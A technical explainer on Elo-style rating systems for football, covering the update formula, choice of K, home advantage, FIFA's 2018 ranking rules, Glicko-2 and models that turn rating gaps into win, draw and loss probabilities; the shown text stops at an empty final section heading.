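# Elo-style ratings as forecasts of football matches: accuracy against the alternatives and known failures

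## What an Elo rating is and why football is hard to forecast

An Elo rating is a number that estimates the current strength of a player or team from past results. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for chess, and it later spread to football and many other sports. The difference between two teams' ratings before a match gives a forecast. After the match, the team that did better than forecast gains points, and its opponent loses the same number. The basic version uses only who played whom and who won, and ignores goals, line-ups and injuries.

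### The formula

The forecast takes the form of an expected score, meaning the average result a team should achieve if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. It depends only on the rating gap, which is the team's rating minus its opponent's:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two equal teams each have an expected score of 0.5. The constant 400 is the scale, and it fixes what a given gap means: at a gap of 400 points the stronger team's expected score is ten times its opponent's, roughly 0.91 against 0.09. Once the match is over, the actual score S replaces guesswork, and the old rating R becomes a new one:

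R′ = R + K(S − E)

The K factor sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose a team rated 1600 plays a team rated 1500, with K = 20. The 100-point gap gives the favourite an expected score of 0.64 and the underdog 0.36. If the favourite wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points. If it loses, it drops 12.8 points. A draw counts as a score of 0.5, which is below the expected 0.64, so the favourite drops 2.8 points. The underdog's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A win for the favourite widens the gap to 114.4 points and raises the favourite's expected score in a rematch to 0.66.

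This rule reduces rating errors over time. If the favourite's true average score against this opponent is 0.64, its gains and losses cancel in the long run. If the true average is 0.70, the favourite gains an average of 1.2 points a match at first, and the rating gap drifts towards 147 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.70.

The level of the ratings is arbitrary. Systems generally start every team at 1500, according to the survey *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), but adding 200 points to every team would not change any forecast. An expected score is also not the same as a chance of winning. An expected score of 0.64 fits either a team that wins 64% of the time and never draws or one that wins 50%, draws 28% and loses 22%.

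### From chess to football

Elo assumed that each player's performance on the day varies around the rating along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that the spread is the same for everyone, and that the better performance wins (Lasek, Szlávik and Bhulai, 2013, *The predictive power of ranking systems in association football*). With Elo's spread of 200 points, a rating gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.638, compared with 0.640 from the logistic formula above. Most versions now use the logistic curve, as *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) notes, and the choice hardly matters at ordinary gaps.

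The logistic version is equivalent to an older model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength s, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). If the rating is defined as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, this probability becomes Elo's formula for E. A team rated 100 points above its opponent is then 1.78 times as strong, so its E is 1.78 / 2.78, or 0.64.

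Elo added the correction after each match. Statisticians who use the Bradley–Terry model usually fit all the strengths at once to a batch of results, whereas Elo's method updates the ratings one result at a time and needs only a pocket calculator. Elo did not prove that the correction was the right one, remarking only that its logic was "evident without algebraic demonstration". *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) shows that, in a match one side must win, the logarithm of the probability of the observed result changes with a team's rating at a rate proportional to S − E. Each Elo correction is therefore a small step in the direction that would have made the latest result more probable. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes the procedure as stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a model one observation at a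 time, with a fixed step size K. A large K makes ratings jump about after every result, while a small K makes them slow to follow a real change. Szczecinski shows that the equivalence with gradient descent is exact only for the logistic curve; with Elo's original normal curve it is a close approximation.

The United States Chess Federation adopted the system in 1960, and the world federation followed in 1970. Bob Runyan applied it to international football in 1997 and published the ratings online, where they continue as the World Football Elo Ratings. FIFA, football's world governing body, has used a version for its women's ranking since 2003. *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football* (Hvattum and Arntzen, 2010) uses regression to convert rating differences into probabilities for each result, and compares the forecasts with those of six benchmark methods.

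FIFA's men's ranking was the last to adopt an Elo-type formula. Until 2018, it averaged the points a team had earned over four years. The FIFA Council approved the new formula in June of that year, and FIFA's *France on top as new Ranking formula introduced* (2018) announced the first table on 16 August. France, the new world champions, were first, and Germany, the previous leaders, were fifteenth.

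### What makes football awkward

Goals are scarce, so the better team often fails to win. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, found that one goal decided 36% of the 2,964 internationals played between June 2018 and October 2021, and another 22% were draws. A single deflection or penalty could therefore have changed the result of 58% of these matches.

Because goals are scarce, football results remain uncertain however good the ratings are. If one team averages 1.6 goals and its opponent 1.0, with goals arriving randomly and independently, the stronger team wins about 51% of the time, draws 25% and loses 24%. Its expected score is 0.64, which corresponds to a rating gap of 100 points. If both averages were ten times higher, the stronger team would have the same proportional edge but would win about 86% of the time.

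Draws also make football hard to forecast. Király and Qian put the share of draws in the English Premier League at about a fifth, and in the international data it was 22% when one team played at home and 24% on neutral ground. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) points out that the original Elo system gives no probability for a draw and ignores the size of a win. A forecaster therefore has to get the draw probability from outside the rating formula.

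Venue also matters, and a forecaster who ignores it will misjudge many matches. In Szczecinski and Roatis's data, the home team won 51% of matches and lost 27%. On neutral ground, the team listed first won 39% and the team listed second won 37%. The home side's average score was about 0.62, which corresponds to a gap of about 85 points on a scale of 400. That figure is rough, since stronger countries may host more often than weaker ones, but it is nearly as large as the gap in the worked example.

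Players also leave, arrive and get injured, and the basic formula accounts for these changes only through the results that follow. If the favourite in the example loses enough players to become only as strong as teams rated 100 points below it, it will lose an average of 2.8 rating points a match against those teams at first, and less as the error shrinks. Its rating will therefore stay too high for a long time. The problem is worse for national teams because they play so seldom. The 2,964 matches above involved 210 teams, or between eight and nine matches per team per year, in a period that included the pandemic.

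Most clubs play nearly all their matches in their national league, and most national teams play nearly all theirs within their confederation, one of the six continental bodies that organise international football. Adding 100 points to every club in one league changes no forecast within that league, because the gaps between clubs stay the same. Only matches against outsiders can show that the whole league is rated too high. Such matches are few, and a handful of clubs or countries play most of them, so there is little evidence for comparing mid-table sides from different leagues.

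### The rival forecasts

There are several alternatives to Elo. Betting odds give market probabilities once the bookmaker's margin is removed. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) treats these as a strong benchmark because prices combine a great deal of public and private information. Goal models forecast how many goals each team will score, usually from separate estimates of attack and defence, then add up the scoreline probabilities for each result. Other rating systems modify Elo. Glicko also stores how uncertain each rating is, and pi-ratings keep separate home and away figures based on goal margins. *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* (Arntzen and Hvattum, 2021) compares Elo team ratings with ratings of individual players. Machine learning methods search for patterns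 in many kinds of match data and may use Elo ratings as an input. Squad values add up the estimated transfer prices of a team's players, usually from the website Transfermarkt, so they can reflect a signing before the player's first match.

Compared with these alternatives, Elo is attractive because it takes little computation, is easy to inspect, and needs no access to a betting market. Király and Qian, who were trying to beat it, called it a valuable baseline that is difficult to improve upon.

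### Ranking teams and forecasting matches

A rating can be used to rank teams or to forecast matches, and a system built for one purpose may do the other badly. A ranking only has to put teams in order. Organisers use that order to seed tournament draws so that the strongest teams do not meet early. When Lasek and colleagues wrote, British work-permit rules for footballers from outside the European Union also depended on the FIFA ranking of the player's country.

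A forecast depends on the size of the rating gap between two teams, while a ranking shows only their order. In FIFA's table of August 2018, France led Belgium by three points. On FIFA's scale of 600, that gives France an expected score of 0.503, so a forecast would treat the teams as almost even although the ranking puts France first. Estimation error makes close rankings even less reliable. By a rule of thumb that Szczecinski derives for ratings that have had time to settle, with K = 20 and a scale of 400, a team needs a lead of about 59 points for 84% confidence that it is really stronger. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) argues that a low rating does not cause a team to play worse, and that if the rating is wrong, so is the probability computed from it.

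Rankings and forecasts also have different aims. FIFA wanted its new formula to be more accurate, but it also wanted a method that was easy to understand and gave teams from every confederation an equal chance to climb. It protected teams from losing points in the knockout rounds of major tournaments. That is reasonable treatment for teams that have got so far, but a quarter-final defeat is evidence about strength that a forecaster would want to use. FIFA also started the new system by keeping the old order and spacing neighbouring teams four points apart, which made for a smooth handover between rankings but gave forecasters arbitrary initial gaps.

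How to test a rating system depends on what it is meant to do. *Dynamic Network 3 -- 0 FIFA Rankings* (2018), a critique of FIFA's older ranking, reports that the higher-ranked team won 69% of the matches that had a winner at the World Cups from 1994 to 2002. This simple measure leaves out draws and gives a narrow favourite the same credit as an overwhelming one. Lasek and colleagues converted the rating points of several systems into expected scores and tested them on 979 internationals from 2011 and 2012. The most accurate single systems were versions of Elo, which beat the official ranking of the time.

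The accuracy of a rating system's forecasts also depends on how its ratings are converted into probabilities. Szczecinski used FIFA's published ratings to forecast international matches from November 2022 to July 2024 in two ways. The first used the probabilities implied by FIFA's update formula, with no home advantage and a 50% chance of a draw between equal teams. The second used the same ratings but fitted the scale, the home advantage and the frequency of draws to earlier matches. Log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, was 0.998 for the first method and 0.891 for the second (lower is better). This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results rose from 37% to 41%. Because the ratings were the same, much of the apparent weakness of FIFA's ranking as a forecaster came from the conversion.

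## Choosing the update rule for a football rating

The basic Elo formula leaves five choices to whoever builds a football rating: what rating teams start with, how large K is, whether some matches count for more, whether the margin of victory matters, and how many points home advantage is worth. Public systems differ on almost all of these. Some of their settings are meant to improve accuracy, while others follow convention or reflect what the organisers want to reward.

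### Starting ratings

The simplest approach is to give every team the same starting rating. In *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Rezaei and Samadi (2026) started every national team at 1500 and updated the ratings through about 49,000 internationals played since 1872. After so many years of results, the starting value hardly affects the current rating of a team that plays regularly. It still matters for a team with few matches, and World Football Elo treats a rating as provisional until the team has played 30.

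A builder with less history can start from an existing estimate. FIFA used its old ranking of June 2018 and gave the team in place R a rating of 1600 − 4(R − 1). The top team began with 1600 points and the 100th with 1204, which implies an expected score of 0.82 for the top team in a match between them. Teams are probably closer in strength in the middle of the ranking than at the top, so this even spacing may have put the best teams too close to the rest.

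Newly promoted clubs raise the same problem every season. If a club that is really 100 points below the league average enters at the average, its surplus passes to its 19 opponents as it loses, roughly five points each, because every Elo update takes from one team what it gives to the other. One solution is to rate the second division too, so that a promoted club arrives with a rating based on its results there. *Ratings of European and South American Football Leagues Based on Glicko-2* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2023) rates the first and second divisions together and also allows for the changes in strength that come with promotion and relegation.

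### The K factor: speed against noise

A larger K makes ratings faster but noisier. Szczecinski gives a formula for each effect, and a short derivation shows where they come from. It is easier to write the expected score with the constant e in place of 10:

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s))

For the usual 400-point scale, s is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174.

To see how fast errors disappear, suppose a team's rating is too low by 50 points and its opponents are about as strong as it really is. When two teams are nearly level, each point of rating gap changes the expected score by 1/(4s), so the team will on average do better than forecast by 50/(4s). Each match then adds an average of K × 50/(4s) points to its rating. In other words, a match removes a fraction K/(4s) of whatever error is left. After 4s/K matches about 63% of the original error has gone, and this number of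 matches is the time constant:

time constant = 4s/K

Luck works against this. Even when the rating is exactly right, a win or defeat in an even match moves it by K/2, which adds K²/4 to the variance of the error. The steady correction meanwhile reduces the existing variance by a fraction of about K/(2s) per match. The two effects balance when

error variance = sK/2

The square root of this variance is the typical error in a rating once it has settled. By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, a rating takes two to three time constants to settle.

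| K (400-point scale) | Time constant (matches) | Matches needed to settle | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 139–208 | 29 |
| 20 | 35 | 69–104 | 42 |
| 40 | 17 | 35–52 | 59 |
| 60 | 12 | 23–35 | 72 |

All these figures come from the formulas. For K = 60, the first worked example in Szczecinski's paper gives 35 to 50 matches for a rating to settle, which is inconsistent with the paper's own formula.

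Tripling K from 20 to 60 cuts the time a rating takes to correct a starting error to a third, but raises the typical error from chance results by about 70%. After a 38-match league season, a third of a club's starting error remains with K = 20, compared with only about 4% with K = 60.

Szczecinski checked the variance formula by simulating 200 runs of a competition among 30 players whose true strengths never changed. At K = 20 the variance was 1,762, against a predicted 1,740. At K = 60 it was 5,807, about 11% above the prediction. The log loss of forecasts made with the nominal formula was 0.59 at K = 20 and 0.62 at K = 60. The higher K added noise to the ratings, and there were no real changes in strength for it to track faster.

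Football departs from these assumptions in two ways. Draws make results less variable, so if a quarter of matches between equal teams are drawn, the error variance falls by about a quarter. Mismatches slow the correction of rating errors, because the expected score changes little with the rating when one side is a heavy favourite. A team that only met opponents rated 400 points above or below it would need about three times as many matches to correct the same error.

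The best K depends on how quickly real strength changes. Suppose a team's strength drifts at random between matches, with a standard deviation of q points. The drift adds q² to the error variance at each match, and the balance becomes

error variance = sK/2 + 2sq²/K

The first term is noise and the second is lag, and their sum is smallest when K = 2q. A K of 20 therefore suits teams that drift by about 10 points per match, or about 60 points over a 38-match season. K = 60 would be right only if teams drifted by about 185 points over a season, enough to turn an even match into one with an expected score of 0.74. Teams also change suddenly, when a manager leaves or the club sells a star, so the rule gives only a rough starting point. Builders try several values on past matches and keep the one that forecast best.

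### Weights for match importance

Many systems use a larger K for matches that matter more. The forecasting argument is that coaches rest players and experiment in friendlies, so these results are weaker evidence of a team's full strength. FIFA also wanted to reward success in the hardest competitions and to stop teams from protecting their position by avoiding friendlies, as they could under the old averaging method.

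Giving important matches more weight makes a rating adjust faster to them, but also makes it noisier. If K is 60 at a World Cup and 20 in a friendly, one lucky win at the World Cup moves a rating as far as three lucky wins in friendlies.

Szczecinski and Roatis tested FIFA's weights on 3,444 internationals played between June 2018 and March 2022. They used the first half of the matches to let the ratings adjust and the second half to measure the mean squared error of the expected scores, which was 0.1340 under FIFA's rule. Giving every match the same weight and using a larger K reduced the error to 0.1295, and choosing the best weight for each category reduced it only slightly more. The best weights were slightly lower for friendlies inside the official calendar windows than for those outside them, whereas FIFA gives friendlies inside the windows twice the weight.

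This is good evidence against FIFA's treatment of friendlies and qualifiers, which made up more than three-quarters of the matches. It does not settle how much a World Cup match should count, because only 64 of the matches were at a World Cup, all in the first half of the data. The larger K, about ten times FIFA's smallest step of 5, is also uncertain. The ratings had started from arbitrary values less than four years earlier, and a large K helps most while ratings are still far from their proper level. Szczecinski and Roatis note that a smaller value might do better later.

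Rating systems use quite different values of K for some types of match. Rezaei and Samadi set K at 60 for the World Cup, 35 for continental championships, 25 for qualifiers and 20 for everything else. World Football Elo uses 60 for the World Cup, 50 for continental championships, 40 for qualifiers, 30 for all other tournaments and 20 for friendlies. When K varies, a team's average K determines its time constant, so the rating of a team that plays mostly friendlies will adjust more slowly than that of a team that plays mostly qualifiers.

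### Goal difference

A 4–0 win is usually stronger evidence than a 1–0 win, and the basic formula treats them alike. World Football Elo deals with this by multiplying K by a factor G that depends on the winning margin N:

- G = 1 for a draw or a one-goal win
- G = 1.5 for a two-goal win
- G = (11 + N)/8 for a win by three goals or more

The multiplier is 1 for a one-goal win. The second goal of the margin adds 0.5, the third adds 0.25, and each further goal adds 0.125, so a 5–0 win counts twice as much as a 1–0 win. This tapering makes sense because the last goals of a rout often come after the losing side has given up or thrown players forward. According to *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, another public system, Football Database, also gives one-goal wins the 1.5 multiplier and leaves only draws at 1.

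The multiplier also makes rating gaps too wide. Strong teams tend to win by more goals than they lose by, so their wins get a larger multiplier than their defeats. Suppose again that one team averages 1.6 goals and its opponent 1.0, with goals arriving randomly and independently. Without a multiplier, repeated matches between them would bring the average gap to about 99 points, which matches the stronger team's true expected score of 0.64. With World Football Elo's multiplier, the gap would settle at about 118 points, which implies an expected score of 0.66. A forecaster can correct most of this error by fitting the scale to past results instead of using the nominal 400.

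Another approach changes the score S and leaves K unchanged. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* converts each result into a continuous score that depends on the margin and on what the ratings had predicted. A heavy favourite can then get less credit for a narrow win. The multiplier cannot do this, because it gives every win at least as much credit as basic Elo does.

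For national teams, Szczecinski and Roatis found that weighting results by goal difference improved forecasts moderately, while adding home advantage and an explicit model of draws improved them more.

### Home advantage

The standard method is to add a fixed number of points, H, to the home team's rating before calculating the expected score:

gap = home rating + H − away rating

The home bonus applies only to that match and is never added to the team's stored rating, but it changes how many points a team gains from a result. With K = 20 and a bonus of H = 100, a home team that beats an equally rated opponent gains 7.2 points, while an away team that does so gains 12.8. Without the bonus, each would gain 10.

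World Football Elo uses 100 points for home advantage, but the right figure can change over time. Home advantage was weaker in the seasons affected by the pandemic, so Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, estimated it separately for matches with and without limits on attendance. Using 100 points when the true advantage was 65 would raise the home side's expected score against an equally rated opponent from 0.59 to 0.64.

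An error of this kind in the home bonus harms forecasts more than ratings. At K = 20 it shifts each rating by less than a point per match, and most of these shifts cancel in a league where every club plays each opponent home and away. Each forecast, however, contains the whole error. National teams have less balanced schedules, and FIFA's formula has no home bonus. If the bonus is worth about 85 points, as the average results of home teams suggest, a country that played only at home against equal opponents would end up about 130 points too high on FIFA's 600-point scale.

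### Three public systems

World Football Elo and FIFA rate men's national teams. Football Club Elo rates European clubs, and researchers often use it to study UEFA competitions. Its settings here come from *Club coefficients in the UEFA Champions League* (2023), which compares Football Club Elo ratings with the coefficients UEFA uses for seeding.

| Setting | World Football Elo | FIFA men's ranking since 2018 | Football Club Elo |
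|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| K factor | 20 to 60, by competition | 5 to 60, by competition and stage | 20 |
| Home advantage | 100 points | None | Included |
| Goal difference | Multiplies K by 1 or more | Ignored | Included |

FIFA calls its K factor the importance of the match. Its highest values look similar to World Football Elo's, but each point is worth less because FIFA uses a 600-point scale. Multiplying FIFA's values by two-thirds converts them to World Football Elo's 400-point scale.

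| Match | World Football Elo K | FIFA K | FIFA K on a 400-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20 | 5 outside calendar windows, 10 inside | 3 or 7 |
| World Cup or continental qualifier | 40 | 25 | 17 |
| Continental championship | 50 | 35, then 40 from the quarter-finals | 23, then 27 |
| World Cup | 60 | 50, then 60 from the quarter-finals | 33, then 40 |

FIFA's system uses a K of 15 for Nations League group matches and 25 for the play-offs and finals. Across the 3,444 internationals in Szczecinski and Roatis's data, FIFA's K averages about 19. On FIFA's scale, that average gives a time constant of about 54 matches, or more than six years for an average national team.

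FIFA also has a special rule for penalty shoot-outs. The winner gets a score of 0.75 and the loser 0.5, so the two scores add up to more than 1. If two equal teams go to penalties in a World Cup semi-final, the winner gains 15 points and the loser's rating stays the same. If one team started 150 points ahead and won the shoot-out, it would gain 6.6 points and the losing underdog would gain 8.4. When a match has a winner but the teams still need penalties to decide a two-legged tie, FIFA counts the match as an ordinary win and defeat. World Football Elo counts a shoot-out as a draw.

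Teams cannot lose points in the knockout rounds of final tournaments. *Morocco Still 6th Despite Brazil’s Exit* (Faouzi, 2026) explains that Brazil therefore stayed fifth in the ranking after losing 2–1 to Norway in the round of 16 of the 2026 World Cup. Under an ordinary update, Brazil would have lost more than 25 points, because it had the higher rating and the match had a K of 50. Winners still gain points under this rule, which, together with the shoot-out rule, slowly inflates the ratings.

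Szczecinski and Roatis found that the squared error of the forecasts rose slightly when they removed the knockout rule, even though that rule ignores defeats. Removing the shoot-out rule made almost no difference. The reason for the rise is unclear, but perhaps the strongest teams had started with ratings too close to the rest, and the extra points the knockout rule left them happened to move their ratings in the right direction. Even so, the rule can distort comparisons between individual teams. It let Belgium keep a total of 85 points on four occasions, two of them after defeats by France. In March 2022 Belgium stood 37 points above France, but without the rule France would have been about 25 points ahead.

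Since March 2026, FIFA (2026) has applied the same formula provisionally during matches, so a goal can immediately move a team up or down the live table.

### One match in two systems

Suppose a team meets an opponent rated 100 points higher in a World Cup group match on neutral ground and wins 2–0. World Football Elo gives the underdog an expected score of 0.36. K is 60 and the two-goal margin multiplies it by 1.5, so the underdog gains

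60 × 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 57.6 points

World Football Elo rounds this to 58. Under FIFA's rule the same 100-point gap gives the underdog an expected score of 0.405, since the scale is 600. K is 50 and the margin does not matter, so the gain is

50 × (1 − 0.405) = 29.7 points

Under each formula, the favourite loses as many points as the underdog gains. After the upset, World Football Elo would make the underdog a slight favourite in a rematch, with an expected score of 0.52. FIFA's formula would still rate it the weaker team, with an expected score of 0.46.

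World Football Elo's update here is about twice FIFA's in raw points but 2.7 times as large on a common scale, because the two systems use different units. A 100-point gap on FIFA's scale equals about 67 points on World Football Elo's, so a 100-point gap in World Football Elo corresponds to 150 points in FIFA's system. With those gaps, the underdog's expected score is 0.36 in both systems, and its gain under FIFA's rule is 32 points, or about 21 on World Football Elo's 400-point scale. The higher K accounts for a factor of 1.8 in the 2.7-fold difference, and the goal multiplier accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5.

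### Glicko: a step size for each team

With a fixed K, Elo treats all ratings as equally precise, so an equally surprising result changes a newcomer's rating as much as that of a club with hundreds of matches behind it. Glickman (2000) regards this as Elo's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His Glicko system also stores a rating deviation (RD) for each player, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glicko-2 adds a volatility, which measures how erratic the player's strength seems to be.

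Glicko-2 does its calculations in smaller units. It subtracts 1500 from each rating and divides by 173.7, the same s as before, to get μ. It also divides the RD by 173.7 to get φ. The expected score of team i against team j is then

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(μ_i − μ_j)))

where

g = 1 / √(1 + 3φ_j²/π²)

The factor g is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is reliable and smaller when it is not. A less reliable opponent rating therefore moves the forecast closer to 0.5 and makes the result change the team's rating less.

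After a single match, the new uncertainty φ′ and the new rating μ′ are

1/φ′² = 1/φ² + g²E(1 − E)

μ′ = μ + φ′²g(S − E)

The first equation adds the information from the match to the information already in the rating, so the RD shrinks. The second equation has the same form as Elo's update, with φ′²g in place of K. The next table converts this step into an equivalent K for a team that plays an equal opponent with an RD of 50.

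| RD before the match | Equivalent K | RD after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 | 248 |
| 200 | 172 | 174 |
| 100 | 53 | 96 |
| 60 | 20 | 59 |

Glicko usually gives a newcomer a starting RD of 350. If that newcomer beats an established team with the same rating and an RD of 60, it gains about 175 points and the established team loses about 7. Unlike basic Elo, Glicko does not keep the total number of points constant, so a newcomer with an inaccurate starting rating distorts other teams' ratings less.

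Without some opposing force the RD would keep shrinking and the ratings would eventually stop moving. Glicko-2 therefore increases the uncertainty before each new rating period by adding the square of the volatility σ:

φ² becomes φ² + σ²

A team that does not play gets this increase but no new results, so its rating changes more than usual in its first matches after a long break.

Glicko is close to Elo for teams that play regularly. Suppose σ is 0.06, which corresponds to a drift of about 10 rating points, and each match is its own period. RD then settles at about 60, where σ raises it as much as each result lowers it, and the equivalent K is about 20. This agrees with the earlier rule that K should be twice the drift per match. Glicko therefore differs most from Elo for newcomers, teams returning from a break and teams whose strength changes suddenly.

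In that last case, Glicko-2 uses the volatility, σ. When a team's results repeatedly disagree with its rating, σ rises, which raises the RD and makes the following updates larger. As the results become consistent again, the uncertainty falls and the rating steadies. Glicko-2 reacts strongly only after several surprising results, since one upset could easily be luck.

Glickman designed Glicko-2 for games between individuals, so football versions have to add home advantage and a way to forecast draws. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* also weights each result by match statistics such as shots. The weight is 1 + κD for a home win and 1 − κD for an away win, with a minimum of 0.1, where D measures how far the home side dominated play and κ sets the strength of the adjustment. With κ = 0.5, a home win counts 1.2 times as much as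 normal if D is 0.4, and 0.8 times as much if D is −0.4.

The same framework can raise a team's RD and volatility at the start of a season or after a transfer window. Standard Glicko-2 does not account for signings or departures, so after a summer of heavy trading it treats a club's old rating as almost as reliable as before. The best version of the framework improved the Brier score by about 4% over standard Glicko-2 on English Premier League matches.

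## Turning a rating gap into win, draw and loss probabilities

An expected score combines the chances of winning and drawing in one number. If W, D and L are a team's chances of a win, a draw and a defeat, then

E = W + D/2

Since the three chances add up to 1, choosing D gives W = E − D/2 and L = 1 − E − D/2. For the 100-point favourite with an expected score of 0.64, D could be anything from 0 to 72%, and the chance of winning falls from 64% to 28% as D rises across that range.

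A forecast therefore needs a rule for the probability of a draw. Every standard rule makes draws most likely when the teams are about equal and less likely as the gap grows. The rules differ in the probability they give a draw between equal teams and in how quickly it falls as the gap grows.

### The draw rule implied by Elo

Elo's update counts a draw as half a win, and this commits it to a particular view of draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backwards from the update to find the outcome probabilities for which it is an exact gradient step:

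W = E²

D = 2E(1 − E)

L = (1 − E)²

One method treats a match as two independent mini-matches without draws, each of which the team wins with probability E. Winning both counts as a win, winning one as a draw and winning neither as a loss. With E = 0.64, the favourite wins 41% of the time, draws 46% and loses 13%. The method predicts that two equal teams will draw half their matches, about twice the usual rate in football.

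This unrealistic assumption makes the ratings only slightly worse but the forecasts much worse, so forecasters normally use Elo for the ratings and another formula for the probabilities.

### Ordered logit and ordered probit

Hvattum and Arntzen used ordered logit regression. This model places the home team's performance relative to its opponent on a line. The performance varies at random around a centre that moves with the rating gap, and two cut-points, c₁ and c₂, divide the line into an away win, a draw and a home win:

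P(away win) = F(c₁ − b × gap)

P(draw) = F(c₂ − b × gap) − F(c₁ − b × gap)

P(home win) = 1 − F(c₂ − b × gap)

In an ordered logit, F is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An ordered probit uses the cumulative normal curve instead. The regression estimates b, c₁ and c₂ from past matches. The coefficient b acts as the scale, setting how much a given rating gap changes the probabilities, and the distance between the cut-points sets how common draws are. If every match has a home team, the regression also accounts for home advantage by shifting both cut-points in the home team's favour.

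Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, followed Hvattum and Arntzen's procedure with ten seasons of matches from the top English, German, Spanish and Italian leagues and from European competitions. They used the first two seasons only to let the ratings settle, fitted the regression to the rating gaps and results of the next three, and tested the forecasts on the last five. They updated the ratings after every match in all ten seasons, but kept the conversion from rating gaps to probabilities fixed during the test.

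The regression can include other variables besides the rating gap. Csurilla and Csató added the venue to an ordered probit, so that neither club gets home advantage in a final on neutral ground.

An ordered model has a weakness when a variable affects draws without favouring either team. When two defensive teams meet, for example, a draw becomes more likely and both teams' chances of winning fall. The ordered model has one coefficient for each variable, which can raise the probability of one team winning and lower the other's, but cannot lower both. A multinomial logit can, because it estimates separate coefficients for a home win and an away win, each relative to a draw. Hvattum (2017) demonstrated the weakness in *Ordinal versus nominal regression models and the problem of correctly predicting draws in soccer*, but found that it made little difference to accuracy in practice. It matters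 least when the rating gap is the only variable, because the gap mainly helps predict which team will win.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's model, published in 1970, adds draws to the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each team a strength q = 10^(rating/400), with the home bonus included in the home team's rating, and assigns a weight to each result:

- home win: q_home
- draw: ν√(q_home × q_away)
- away win: q_away

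Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The draw parameter ν (nu) sets how common draws are, and when ν = 0 their probability is zero.

In *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) used this model to make the forecasts in an Elo baseline. They tried a range of settings on about 900,000 club matches from seasons that began before 2021, and the best were K = 35, a home advantage of 100 points and ν = 0.8.

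With these settings, a home team is 10^(100/400) = 1.778 times as strong as a visitor with the same rating. The weights are 1.778 for a home win, 0.8 × √1.778 = 1.067 for a draw and 1 for an away win. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.845, gives probabilities of 46%, 28% and 26%. If the home team is rated 200 points higher, the total gap is 300 points, the weights become 5.623, 1.897 and 1, and the probabilities become 66%, 22% and 12%.

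The ratio of wins to defeats does not depend on ν. In the match between equally rated teams, it is 46.2 to 26.0, so the home team has a 64% chance of winning if the match is not drawn, the same figure that Elo's formula gives for a 100-point gap. The home team's expected score is only 0.60 because draws bring it closer to 0.5.

To deal with this difference, a forecaster can use Davidson's expected score in the rating update, as Szczecinski and Djebbi did in their κ-Elo, so that the rating gaps adjust to the new formula. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep ordinary Elo ratings and divide the scale in the forecast by 1 + ν/2. With ν = 0.8, the scale falls from 400 to 286, and a total gap of 100 points gives a 50% chance of a win, 27% of a draw and 23% of a loss, which restores the expected score of 0.64.

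The share of draws in past matches gives a quick estimate of the draw parameter:

ν ≈ 2D/(1 − D)

If a quarter of matches are draws, ν is about 0.67. Elo's implicit rule is equivalent to ν = 2. Szczecinski and Djebbi were uneasy about values below 1, because these make a draw between equal teams less likely than a win for either side. They cautiously recommended ν = 1, but equal teams then draw a third of their matches, which is high for football. In their test on ten Premier League seasons, ν = 0.7 and ν = 1 usually gave similar results. In the two seasons with the fewest draws, 2013–14 and 2018–19, the log loss was 0.93 with ν = 0.7 and 0.96 with ν = 1.

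Davidson's model and the ordered logit differ most when the teams' ratings are far apart. The ordered logit in the next table has cut-points that match Davidson's forecast for equally rated teams and a slope that gives the same 66% chance of a home win at a 200-point lead. Each cell lists the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win.

| Home team's rating lead | Davidson's model | Ordered logit |
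|---|---|---|
| −200 | 26%, 28%, 46% | 28%, 28%, 44% |
| 0 | 46%, 28%, 26% | 46%, 28%, 26% |
| 200 | 66%, 22%, 12% | 66%, 21%, 13% |
| 400 | 80%, 15%, 5% | 81%, 12%, 6% |

When the home team leads by 400 points, Davidson's model makes a draw 3.4 times as likely as an away win, and this ratio keeps growing with the gap. In the ordered logit the ratio is 1.9 and cannot exceed 2.3. A model with independent random goals, averaging 2.5 for the favourite and 0.5 for the underdog, gives a home win 81%, a draw 13% and an away win 5%, so its ratio of draws to away wins lies between the other two. For most matches, the choice of formula matters less than fitting its parameters to football results.

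The adjacent-categories model extends the same idea to any number of ordered results. The weight of result y is

e^(α_y + δ_y × gap/s)

where α sets how common the result is and δ is its score, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. With three results and a score of 0.5 for the draw, this is Davidson's model, and ν equals e^α for the draw. With five results it can also use the winning margin. Szczecinski gives values based on Premier League results that separate wins by one or two goals from wins by three or more. For equal teams without home advantage, they imply a 26% chance of a draw, a 29% chance for each team of a win by one or two goals, and an 8% chance for each of a bigger win.

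### Separate models for rating and forecasting

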